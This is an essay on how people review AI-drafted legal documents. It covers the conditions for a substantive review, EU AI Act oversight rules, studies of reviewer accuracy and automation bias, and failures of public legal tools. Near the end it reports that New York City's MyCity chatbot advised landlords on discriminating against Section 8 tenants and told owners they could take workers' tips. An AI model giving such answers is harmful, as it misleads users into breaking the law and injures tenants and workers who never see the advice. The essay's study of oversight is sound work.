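New York's Part 161 includes a model rule that individual judges can adopt. Under it, anyone who files an AI-assisted document must "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated material. The rule does not specify what a careful review involves. Williams finds the same gap throughout New York's court rules, policies and bar guidance, which require people to understand their tools, verify the output and certify the result but do not explain how.

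A review is substantive if the reviewer can find the errors that matter, looks for them, and can act on them. The reviewer therefore needs competence in the relevant field and jurisdiction, access to the full sources and the client's facts, enough time, a view formed independently of the draft, and the authority to change or reject it.

### What fails when a condition is missing

A reviewer needs to know the relevant field of law as it applies in the client's jurisdiction. A housing volunteer who does not know employment law could easily approve the memo that gave a dismissed worker 180 days to file a discrimination charge. An employment lawyer from a state with no qualifying agency may have given the 180-day answer correctly for years, and could give it again to a worker who has 300 days.

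Without the facts, such as the payment terms in the hospital's contract, even an expert can judge only whether a draft is plausible. Reviewers also need the full sources, because an extract chosen by software may stop just before an exception.

Suppose a firm gives a competent associate the whole file and 20 minutes to review a brief with 40 citations. That leaves 30 seconds per citation, which is enough to confirm that a case exists but not to read the cited passage. The associate will end up doing a source check by hand, even if the firm calls it a review in its policy.

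A reviewer also needs the power to act. A paralegal may notice that the memo ignores the state agency, but if only a manager can stop the advice centre's software from sending it the next morning, the worker may still receive the wrong deadline.

Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, a column for Thomson Reuters, argues that reviewers need an independent view because of anchoring, the tendency of a first impression to distort later judgments. He cites experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a random number from a spinning wheel influenced people's estimates of unrelated quantities. Martin argues that an AI draft is a more tempting anchor than a random number because it is plausible and well organised. A lawyer who starts from the draft has already accepted its framing of the problem and is then only editing.

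Martin runs LawDroid, the company behind CiteCheck AI, and his column cites no test of AI drafts. The size of the effect is also uncertain because an experienced lawyer reading a memo is in a different position from someone guessing a number. The precaution is still worth taking because it takes little effort.

His own remedy is to ask the AI system for three different ways to frame the problem, each with its strongest argument and most serious weakness, and to tell it not to write a draft yet. This gives the lawyer more options, but they all come from the same system. If it has missed the 300-day deadline, all three framings may conclude that the worker is too late. Writing down an expected answer before asking the system anything protects the lawyer better.

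Lawyers who have to do the research first may wonder what they gain from the draft. Williams cites the "verification-value paradox", in which the time AI saves increases the need to verify its output by hand, often leaving a negligible net gain. But an independent view can be much shorter than a second draft. For the memo, a lawyer could note in a few minutes that the worker wants to bring a race claim against a private employer, that she lost her job 200 days ago, and that the deadline may depend on the state. In a complicated appeal, the same exercise might take a day, and a net gain is less likely.

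Meeting these conditions does not ensure a review. The lawyer in *Farris* could have changed anything in his brief, but he did not adequately verify it.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and sets conditions for human oversight of those it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers (the organisations that develop these systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the Commission's *Article 26*, deployers (the organisations that use the systems) must assign oversight to suitable people. The table compares both provisions with the conditions for a substantive review.

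| Condition for a substantive review | Closest requirement in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Competence in the field and jurisdiction | The overseer must have the necessary competence and training, and be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output. |
| Access to full sources and facts | The Act requires "necessary support" but does not mention sources or a case file. |
| Enough time | The Act does not mention time, although "necessary support" might include it. |
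| A view formed independently of the draft | The overseer must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. |
| Authority to change or reject the text | The overseer must have the necessary authority and be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. |

The Act matches these conditions most closely on authority. It is weakest on the independent view, since a judge can be fully aware of automation bias and still read the draft before forming a view. Article 14 requires two people to verify a result separately before anyone acts on it, but only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, and with exceptions.

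Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, even though the bias also has individual, motivational and organisational causes that providers may not control. For example, a company can add a warning to a court's drafting tool, but it can't reduce the number of drafts the court expects a judge to approve each day. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the duty will be hard to enforce. Proving that a person relied too much on a system often requires knowing the correct decision, which in many cases nobody can establish.

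These oversight rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes judicial uses. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court that installs a drafting tool in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for almost three years before Article 14 applies.

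The category covers systems that a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, uses to help research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, according to the copy of the Act published by SpringLex (2024). A law firm that drafts a client's claim with AI is not acting for a judicial authority, so its drafting tool would not normally fall into this category.

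The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives as examples of high-risk systems one that drafts the reasoning of a judgment and one that analyses the facts of a case and selects precedents for the judge. Tools that transcribe hearings or search a database by keyword are not high-risk. A court cannot avoid the rules by having a judge approve every draft. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's draft guidelines require human oversight of high-risk systems and do not exempt a system because it has such oversight. The guidelines were still open for comment in May 2026, so details may change.

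One of the Commission's examples supports the case for forming a view first. In it, a tool compares a judgment the judge has already drafted with the case file and lists factual questions the draft seems not to address. The Commission considers this tool exempt from the high-risk rules because it improves work a person has already completed, provided that it does not suggest answers or otherwise materially influence the judge's findings of fact. This exemption does not cover a tool that writes the first draft.

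### A review from start to finish

The following order puts the reviewer's own research before the draft's answer. Each step includes its result for the 180-day memo.

1. State the question and the facts. The reviewer takes these from the client's file and, if necessary, from the client. The worker wants to know whether she can still file a charge. The reviewer notes the date of her dismissal, the kind of employer and the discrimination she alleges, and asks which state she worked in.
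2. Identify the governing law independently. The reviewer looks for the rule in an official source or a reliable reference work before studying the draft's citations. The EEOC's guidance gives both deadlines.
3. Read each source at the cited place and around it. In a statute, this means the whole provision and any definitions it depends on. In a judgment, it means enough of the text to know who is speaking and what the court decided. The sentence quoted in the memo goes on to state the exception.
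4. Test the inference from the source to the claim. The reviewer asks what else has to be true for the claim to follow. The general deadline of 180 days makes this worker late only if no qualifying agency covers her complaint, which the memo never establishes.
5. Search for contrary and later authority. A citator helps with judgments, while statutes and regulations need a check for amendments. Here the reviewer consults the current list of agencies on the EEOC's website and finds the decisions on the 60-day wait at the state agency.
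6. Test the result against the client's aims. The worker wants her job back. The correct advice is therefore to file now and use the company's grievance procedure at the same time, even if she has 100 days left.
7. Record the changes and sign. The reviewer notes what was wrong and what replaced it, checks the final version once more, and puts a name to it. The last check matters because an edit can introduce a new error, especially if an AI system made it.

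The reviewer first notices the error in step 2, when they find the 300-day deadline in the EEOC's guidance. A reviewer who skipped that step could still catch it in step 3 by reading to the end of the sentence.

This overlap is useful, but it depends on where the missing rule is. If the exception were in a different statute, reading around the quotation would not help, and the reviewer would have to find it in step 2 or step 5. The answer from step 1 is also essential, because until the reviewer knows where the worker was employed, the reviewer can correctly say only that she may have more time.

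The reviewer sometimes has to return to an earlier step. For example, a reviewer who learns about the 60-day wait in step 5 then needs to ask whether the worker has already contacted the state agency, which leads back to step 1.

### How to divide the effort

Not every text needs all seven steps in full. The ABA's Opinion 512 ties the amount of verification to the tool and the task, but a lawyer still has to decide which tasks need the most verification. Williams borrows three measures from risk analysis: how often a failure occurs, how severe it is, and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm.

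Multiplying the chance of an error, the loss it would cause, and the chance that it goes unnoticed gives a rough expected loss. Suppose one in ten AI-written lists of possible arguments includes a bad suggestion that would waste $50 of a lawyer's time, and the lawyer spots four out of five of these immediately. The expected loss is $1 per list (0.1 × $50 × 0.2). Now suppose only one deadline memo in a hundred is wrong, but a wrong memo costs the client a $40,000 claim and only one client in twenty notices the mistake. The expected loss is $380 per memo (0.01 × $40,000 × 0.95), so the memos need far more review even though they contain fewer errors.

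These figures are invented, and according to Williams, there is no body of evidence that provides real ones for legal AI tools. A lawyer's own experience with a tool can also be misleading. A tool that summarises short documents well may perform badly on long ones or on another state's law, and its performance can change when the developer updates the model without changing its name.

Even without exact rates, a lawyer can usually judge how harmful an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the reader would notice it. The table applies these questions to four kinds of text.

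| Text | Harm from an error | Can anyone undo it? | Would the reader notice? | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of possible arguments for the lawyer's own use | Wasted research time | Yes | Usually, once research starts | A quick read, then full review of any argument the lawyer adopts |
| Court brief | A lost argument or a sanction | Sometimes, by prompt correction | The opponent or the judge may | A competent person reads every source and spends most time on those that decide the case |
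| Advice that a deadline has passed | A lost claim | Not after the real deadline | Rarely | All seven steps before the client acts on it |
| Liability clause in a contract | A large loss that the client can't recover | Only if the other side agrees | Rarely, until something goes wrong | All seven steps, with the whole contract and the payment terms |

The reader's ability to notice an error deserves more weight than it usually gets. No opponent or judge reads a letter of advice, and a client who needed help finding a deadline is unlikely to notice if it is wrong.

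A general instruction to verify does not help with these choices. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case from a federal court in Mississippi, in which a lawyer filed documents with hallucinations even though the law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output. Williams attributes this to the policy, which did not specify how much verification this tool and task required. That may be part of the reason, but even a brief look at the sources exposes many hallucinations, so the lawyer may have ignored the policy.

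An automated source check can properly handle the lookups and the word-for-word comparison of quotations, before the review and again on the final version. The software can also fetch the documents for the reviewer to read.

The reviewer still has to deal with anything the software could not confirm. A score for whether a source supports a claim can help the reviewer decide what to read first, but it does not justify leaving a source unread, because models accept too many citations to real cases that do not support the claim.

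### Reviews that meet only some of the conditions

Suppose a firm gives a second AI system the worker's file and a legal database, and asks it to reach an answer before seeing the memo. The system might well find the 300-day deadline. It would have better access to the sources than many volunteers, would not run out of time, and would produce its answer independently of the memo.

However, a second AI system may make the same errors as the first, such as missing an exception, if both learned from similar texts or search the same database. In Demir's test, requiring two models to agree roughly halved the number of wrong citations. The second system also cannot take responsibility for the result, and three rounds of AI review did not protect the lawyer in *Flycatcher*. A second system works best as an extra search for errors. If such systems became more reliable than lawyers at finding errors,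 the case for human review would rest mainly on responsibility, because a person would still have to decide whether to adopt the advice and answer for it.

A junior lawyer who has the memo and a legal database, but not the client's file, can do much of the legal work. She can find that the statute contains two deadlines and that the state determines which one applies. Without the file, she can't tell which deadline applies to the worker or whether the advice serves the worker's aims. Her contribution depends on what she is allowed to do next. If she can return the memo and ask where the worker was employed, and a colleague with the file completes the review, together they can meet the conditions. If her job is only to mark the memo as approved or rejected, she may approve it because nothing in it contradicts the statute's general rule.

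A specialist who reads only the passages that software has flagged can miss errors elsewhere, however competent she is. If a checker flagged nothing in the 180-day memo, she would never open it. Even if it flagged one sentence, the error might lie in a factual assumption on another page. Her expertise is most useful if she reads the question, the facts and the whole draft first, then uses the flags to find further places to check.

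### Review by sampling

A firm with thousands of AI drafts may want to review a random sample and infer the quality of the rest. Litigation offers a precedent in technology-assisted review, which courts have accepted for more than a decade. In this process, people check samples to estimate the software's recall, the share of relevant documents that it found.

Suppose the software sorts 100,000 emails and marks 20,000 as relevant. Lawyers read a random 1,000 of the marked emails and agree that 600 are relevant, which suggests that about 12,000 of the 20,000 are relevant. They then read a random 1,000 of the 80,000 emails that the software rejected and find 5 relevant ones, which suggests that it missed about 400. The estimated recall is 12,000 ÷ 12,400, or about 97%. Because 5 is a small number, the software could plausibly have missed from about 130 to 930 relevant emails, so recall could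 be as low as 93%. The parties can decide whether that is good enough or read a larger sample.

Williams says this is possible because the software sorts a fixed set of documents, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the standard for the result is itself a rate. In Williams's view, a generated brief has none of these properties. Establishing the right answer may take as much work as writing the brief again. Statistical estimates do not apply because the brief is a single piece of writing rather than a sample from a larger set. And one fabricated citation in a filed brief is a different kind of failure from missing 5% of the relevant emails.

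The arguments about cost and about the standard are convincing, but the one about uniqueness is weaker than it seems. Each email is unique too, and a recall of 97% measures how the software performed on the whole collection, not whether it missed a particular email. A firm could likewise group drafts produced with the same tool and instructions for the same type of task, and measure how often the process goes wrong.

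Williams's own research agenda depends on this kind of measurement, since it calls for failure rates for each task and for software that lets legal organisations test AI tools on their own documents. The objection to statistics therefore makes most sense as a claim that failure rates are limited in what they can establish about a particular brief.

An advice centre might produce 2,000 deadline memos a year with the same AI system, select 200 at random, and have a competent lawyer take each one through all seven steps. If six contain a wrong deadline, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 6%. The centre might find that all six errors involved workers from states with a 300-day deadline, and change its instructions to make the system ask for the worker's state.

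The measurement requires a full review of each memo in the sample, which takes 100 hours of a lawyer's time at half an hour per memo. An easier measure, such as the share of drafts that reviewers accept without changes, can be misleading. As Williams notes, a high acceptance rate may reflect either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. The estimate also becomes outdated quickly, because a new model or a different mix of clients can change the error rate.

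Even if the lawyer finds no errors in 200 memos, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or 30 wrong memos a year. At an error rate of 3%, about 60 workers would be given a wrong deadline, and the sample would include only 6 of them. The centre can use the result to repair or withdraw the tool, but a person still needs to review each memo before a worker gives up a claim because of it.

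## How well human reviewers catch errors

If 3% of the advice centre's 2,000 deadline memos are wrong, a lawyer who reviews them all sees 1,940 correct memos and 60 wrong ones, and her review protects workers only if she notices the wrong ones.

Researchers who study how people use machines call the goal "appropriate reliance", which means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Williams explains that it has two measures, how often a person accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

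Suppose the lawyer accepts 95% of the correct memos and catches 70% of the wrong ones. She sends back 97 correct memos, and 18 wrong memos still reach workers. Overall, she makes the right decision on about 94% of the memos. A colleague who approves every memo unread makes the right decision on 97%, but all 60 wrong memos reach workers. The careless reviewer would therefore look better if the two were compared only on overall accuracy.

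### Why reviewers accept wrong output

Automation bias, or relying too much on a system's output, makes reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. The bias can be hard to notice because a reviewer who accepts nearly everything is right whenever the tool is right. Laux and Ruschemeier note that it is much older than generative AI and is well documented in aviation.

One reason lawyers miss AI errors is that they misunderstand the tool. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in the early sanctions cases repeatedly said they had not known AI could invent information, or had thought of the tool as a curated database like Westlaw. A lawyer who believes a case comes from a curated database has little reason to check whether it exists.

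Reviewers also miss errors because wrong output can sound reasonable. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One described asking the AI tools in Westlaw and LexisNexis whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer might cite a real case and explain when a court would accept the defence, but the case would not contain what the tool claimed.

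A reviewer may miss an error because of automation bias or because they don't know the relevant law. A housing volunteer who approves the 180-day memo may not know about the 300-day deadline, and might have given the same answer without AI. To separate the two causes, researchers have to compare people who saw the wrong output with similar people who worked without it.

People's judgments can also be biased and inconsistent without AI. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, lists studies that found anchoring, confirmation bias and hindsight bias in human judges. Other studies found extreme differences between judges in asylum and immigration cases, even though the courts assigned cases at random.

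### A court with four minutes per case

The most detailed evidence on human review of AI output in legal work comes from debt collection cases in Los Angeles. If a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, which grants the claim without a trial. Only 6% of defendants in these cases respond, so there is usually no opponent to point out errors. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive up to 30,000 such requests a year. The files average 55 pages, and the court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

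In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments that a court had granted to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders. In 4% of the cases, they found a major defect that should have barred judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10%, they found an inconsistency that should have reduced the sum awarded. In 32%, the company should have had to amend its papers before getting judgment. They estimate that the court may issue more than a thousand erroneous judgments of this kind each year.

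The court used human reviewers, without the researchers' tool, to check requests for judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, 6 had a defect that should have barred judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the grounds the audit covered.

The researchers then worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build a tool called the Default Assistant. For each requirement, a language model first picks out relevant quotations and tables from the file. The software checks that these appear in the file. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied". The reviewer sees the quotations next to the recommendation and can open the original page.

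To test the tool, the researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes, and randomly assigned each to work with or without it. Every student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, and the researchers compared 204 case reviews from each group. They treated the majority view of three research assistants, who had studied each file separately, as the correct answer.

Averaged across the requirements, students with the tool were 25.9% faster and about 94% accurate, compared with about 88% for students without it. This difference of 5.3 percentage points is a 6.0% relative improvement, so students with the tool made about half as many errors. The table compares both groups with the tool's recommendations. Its last row is a simple average of the other rows.

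| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company proves the date of the last payment and sued in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| The company proves the balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| The company proves the debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| The company proves who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
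| A contract or statement shows that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| The file contains a valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| The request does not exceed the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average | 88% | 93% | 94% |

Students were about five points more accurate with the tool than without it, but only about one point more accurate than the tool alone. The study did not show that the one-point gain was statistically significant, and on the last requirement the students with the tool did slightly worse than the tool alone. The study is therefore good evidence that the tool helped the students, but weak evidence that their review made the results more accurate.

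Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The published rates imply that students with the tool wrongly failed a valid requirement about half as often as students without it. Students with the tool also caught more of the real defects, 75 of 89 compared with 67. Most of that difference came from comparing the request with the complaint, where students with the tool caught 17 of 18 defects and those without it caught 11.

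The result is less clear for the defects that matter most to a debtor. Students with the tool rejected 9 of the 11 cases in which a defect should have barred judgment, compared with 8 for students without it. That difference is too small to show that the tool prevents the worst errors.

### What happened when the tool was wrong

The tool gave a wrong recommendation on about 7% of the requirements, and the students caught most of these mistakes. Worledge and colleagues counted over-reliance only where a student followed a wrong recommendation on a question that a student without the tool had answered correctly. Over-reliance affected few cases for any one requirement, but it appeared across requirements. Students gained more from following correct recommendations than they lost from over-reliance.

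If the students caught more than half of the wrong recommendations, they must have accepted roughly 93% to 97% of the correct ones to reach 94% accuracy overall. Some of their errors therefore came from overruling the tool when it was right. A warning to trust the tool less might have helped them catch more wrong recommendations, but it could also have led them to reject more correct ones.

The task suited human review because the students had a checklist of what to look for and a file containing everything they needed. A lawyer who reviews a brief has neither advantage, so omissions would probably be harder to catch. But the students were new to the work, and court staff with months of experience might use the tool better.

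The session took four hours. Over several months, reviewers might start accepting recommendations without opening the quotations, or tire of false alarms and ignore the tool. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court to examine these effects.

### When AI revises a good draft

The reviewers in Los Angeles compared short answers with documents. A lawyer who asks AI to polish a finished memo has a different problem, because the AI may introduce errors through small changes to sentences the lawyer already considers correct. The Maryland law partners described this kind of failure when they blamed an AI editing tool for their inaccurate quotations.

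A randomised trial at the University of Minnesota included such a revision task. Its participants were about 100 upper-level law students, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The problem concerned servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that can bind later owners of an object. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes four tasks:

1. Students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources and write a memo explaining the rule. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the control group worked without AI.
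2. Both groups answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. Both groups had up to 60 minutes to write a second memo that applied the rule to a client's situation. They could consult their first memo but not AI.
4. Both groups had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

In the first task, students with AI finished sooner and improved their work by 50% to 70%, according to Minnesota Law. They also wrote better memos than the control group in the third task. The researchers had predicted that these students would do worse once they lost access to AI, because they would have thought less about the sources.

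Daniel Schwarcz, one of the four professors who ran the trial, said in the American Arbitration Association's podcast episode *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that this advantage disappears after controlling for the quality of the first memo. He concluded that AI had helped the students understand the rule. But the students could consult their first memo during the third task, so better notes might explain some of the advantage. The researchers had also told the AI group to check the output against the sources and ask follow-up questions, so the result provides little evidence about students who accept the first answer.

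In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz said that using AI well can "make you a better lawyer." That is hard to establish with a three-hour experiment, and he acknowledged on the podcast that the trial cannot show long-term effects. He still bans AI for his first-year students.

In the revision task, students with weak memos tended to improve them, but those with strong memos often made them worse. Schwarcz suspects that the students were tired, had too little time and deferred too much to Gemini, which made precise statements vaguer. He added that writers can easily miss such changes because they already know what they meant. He described this explanation as speculation.

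Chance may also explain part of the pattern. A memo's score depends partly on luck, such as how a grader reads an ambiguous sentence, so if someone regraded the same memos without any revision, the highest scores would tend to fall a little and the lowest would tend to rise a little. A group that revised by hand could have shown how much of the change was due to AI, but every student used Gemini for this task.

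Earlier trials suggest that AI's effect on strong students also depends on the model. Choi and Schwarcz (2023) found in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* that the effect of GPT-4 on law exams depended heavily on a student's starting skill. According to Schwarcz, a reasoning model and a tool with retrieval helped strong students as well in a later trial. This appears to be the trial of OpenAI's o1-preview and the legal tool Vincent AI in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026).

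Until there is better evidence, a lawyer can use software that marks every changed word to compare a document before and after an AI revises it. The lawyer still has to decide whether an edit, such as "may" in place of "must", changes the advice.

### How often people check

The participants in these experiments had set aside time for the work and knew that someone would assess it. John and colleagues surveyed 380 undergraduate law students in India about their everyday habits, and 52.6% said they only "sometimes" cross-checked AI output. Although 81.6% knew that submitting invented cases to an Indian court can lead to contempt proceedings, 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

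The students also rated how often they checked AI citations by hand. Those who had come across invented citations several times averaged 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. John and colleagues suggest that bad experiences may make students more careful. The difference could also arise because students who check more citations find more fakes. Some of the 80 students who reported never seeing an invented citation may have seen one without realising it.

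The survey found that many students who knew the penalty for citing an invented case still didn't check their citations every time. It relied on a convenience sample and self-reports, so it cannot show how often law students in general check citations.

### No test of practising lawyers

No published experiment appears to have measured how many known errors practising lawyers or judges catch when they review AI drafts. Williams notes that existing studies of legal AI do not measure how easy its failures are to detect. There also seems to be no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI-written legal text.

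Schwarcz would like to repeat his work with experienced lawyers, but he would need about 100 of them for three hours each and has not found the funding. He expects senior lawyers to benefit more from AI because much of their job is judging other people's drafts. That is plausible for errors within their field, but nobody has tested it.

Court decisions cannot fill this gap, because the errors that reviewers catch before filing usually leave no public trace.

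### False assurance and misplaced blame

Some critics argue that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people often cannot perform the oversight that policies expect of them. He argues that if a policy treats their involvement as a safeguard anyway, an agency can adopt a flawed system without fixing it, and the public gets a false sense of security.

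According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the European Parliament also warned, while the EU was preparing the AI Act, that relying on a human to correct the system "is not feasible in all cases". The explanatory notes to the final Act no longer contain that warning.

The Los Angeles study gives some support to both sides of this argument. The court's staff reviewed every request but let serious defects through, and a debtor who knew only that an attorney had checked the case would have trusted the judgment too much. In the experiment, however, reviewers with training and more time caught most of the tool's mistakes. Whether oversight gives false assurance depends on the task and the reviewer's resources, which a general requirement for human review does not specify.

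Williams also argues that legal institutions substitute procedure for evidence, requiring training, checklists, written policies and human review when they can't find out how often a tool fails. For example, the technology division of New York's courts approves AI tools for judges and staff, but its approval means only that a tool is technologically safe, not that it is suitable for any particular legal task. A committee of the state's bar association questioned whether lawyers can supervise a tool they don't understand, but still told them to vet tools for reliability. In *Withers*, the court ordered a lawyer who had ignored the firm's verification policy to take training courses on AI.

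A review procedure can work even if nobody has measured its effect. The unaided students in Los Angeles rejected more defective cases than the court had, and the researchers think the students' checklist may have contributed. But Williams is right that a certificate of review proves only that somebody signed it. This criticism is strongest when an institution has no evidence that its procedure works and still treats compliance as proof that the output is safe.

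In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly protects the system and its makers by taking the blame for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent.

This description does not fit the lawyer in *Flycatcher*, who could have gone to a library and read his cases. It is a much better fit for an associate whose partner allows 20 minutes for a brief with 40 citations and then blames the associate for a false one. It may also fit people who represent themselves and lack the training or databases to check a filing well.

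Courts have good reason to hold the signer responsible, because otherwise everyone could blame the software. But they can also ask who chose the tool and set the deadline. The supervision duties in the ABA's Model Rules, and the High Court's warning to law firm managers in *Ayinde*, already allow the people in charge to be held partly responsible.

### Making human review more effective

More accurate tools would leave reviewers with fewer errors to catch. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, 4% of the final output is wrong. Suppose a better tool is wrong only 2% of the time, but reviewers become complacent and catch just 30% of its errors. The final output is then wrong 1.4% of the time, so the better tool still reduces harm. The remaining errors may be subtler, however, and a manager might use the tool's good record to justify cutting the time for review.

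Giving reviewers more time may cost less than it sounds. The research assistants in the Los Angeles audit averaged 14 minutes per case, about ten more than the court's attorneys. Ten extra minutes for each of 30,000 requests would take 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of three full-time attorneys. That seems worth paying for if it prevents even a few hundred wrongful judgments. However, the court's caseload is growing, and the study did not test extra time separately from the checklist and training.

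Another improvement is to show the evidence for each claim, as the Default Assistant does. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while explanations that helped people verify the answer could reduce over-reliance. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 law students analysed legal complaints. According to Worledge and colleagues, AI highlighting of the original text cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

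Displaying evidence can also mislead reviewers, because the tool selects what they see. For example, the quotation in the 180-day memo is accurate but stops before the exception, so a reviewer would still have to open the full provision to find it.

Organisations can also measure how well their reviewers perform. Green proposes requiring government agencies to show evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it. A law firm could test its reviewers by planting known errors in some drafts, mixing those drafts with correct ones, and counting what the reviewers accept and reject. If they caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a plausible range of about 67% to 89%. The firm would need to remove every planted error before a draft reached a client or a court. It could also compare catch rates for different types of error. If reviewers caught most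 false quotations but few missing exceptions, the firm would know to have them spend more time on independent research.

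## Review of legal information published for the public

If the reviewer of a court filing misses an error, the opposing party or the judge may still catch it. No opponent or judge checks a free guide to tenants' rights, a question-and-answer page about dismissal, or a chatbot that answers legal questions, so the publisher's own review is usually the last.

Readers will struggle to find an error themselves. They come to the page because they don't know the law, and many have no access to a legal database. If the page mistakenly says that a deadline has passed, a reader will often give up, so the publisher never receives a complaint.

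Suppose the advice centre turns its 180-day memo, which misled one person, into a web page that 10,000 people read in a year. If one reader in fifty lost a job between 180 and 300 days ago in a state with the longer deadline, 200 people will read that they are too late when they may not be. Careful review takes little time relative to the number of readers, because five hours of a lawyer's work comes to less than two seconds per reader.

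A published guide can also become wrong when the law changes, even if no one edits it. In July 2026, the EEOC moved its list of qualifying state agencies out of the federal regulations, so any page that sent readers to the old section became wrong.

Chatbots are even harder to review. A lawyer can read a guide before publication, but a chatbot writes each answer after the user asks a question. The lawyer can review the material behind the chatbot and try sample questions, but can't approve each user's answer in advance.

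### A "robot lawyer" without lawyers

In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the company promised "ironclad" demand letters, contracts and complaints for small claims court, as well as help with speeding and parking tickets. Its website also attributed praise to the Los Angeles Times. The FTC traced the quotation to a platform where high school students post their own writing, according to Gizmodo's *DoNotPay Has to Pay Up Over World's First Robot Lawyer*.

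The FTC's central allegation was that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" worked at the level of a human lawyer when it produced documents and advice, and had not hired or retained lawyers to test the quality and accuracy of its legal features. In a passage of the complaint quoted by Techdirt, the FTC also said that the service's technologies, including a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT, had not been trained on a comprehensive and current collection of US law.

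The letters could have been good even without such training, since software can also retrieve current law when a user asks a question. Lawyers could have tested the letters to find out, but DoNotPay allegedly never asked any to do so.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 14 January 2025 required it to pay $193,000. The company may now claim that its service operates like a human lawyer only if the claim is not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence", meaning tests, studies or similar evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods the profession generally accepts as accurate. The company must also keep records of complaints, refund requests and any tests that cast doubt on its claims.

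The order restricts what DoNotPay may claim about its service. It does not require a lawyer to review the letters, so the company could go on selling untested ones if it described them without misleading anyone. The order also required the company to email customers who first subscribed between 2021 and 2023, but the prescribed email is about the advertising. It does not advise customers to have their old letters or court papers checked, so someone whose claim had failed because of a faulty letter would not learn this from the email.

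### Wrong answers on an official website

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot for business owners in 2023, on Microsoft's cloud platform. The news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024. The chatbot advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants in Section 8 housing, a federal rent support programme, and told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips, according to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot*.

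The people most at risk from these answers were tenants and workers, who never saw them. A landlord who reads that he may turn a tenant away has little reason to question it, and the tenant has no way of knowing that the landlord consulted a chatbot.

The city kept the chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) describes a panel discussion in which Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, mentioned a lawsuit over a wrong answer from an Air Canada chatbot. He said a government could not risk losing trust like that "even one time". Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

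Eric Adams, then mayor, defended the chatbot and said improvements would make it the best of its kind, according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business…*. But a business owner who consulted the official website in the meantime could not tell which answers the developers had already fixed.

His successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that he would shut the chatbot down. At a press conference about the city's budget gap, he called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), his administration did not yet have a date for taking it down. VICE reported that it had been discontinued, but the date it went offline is unclear. It had remained available for nearly two years after reporters exposed its errors.

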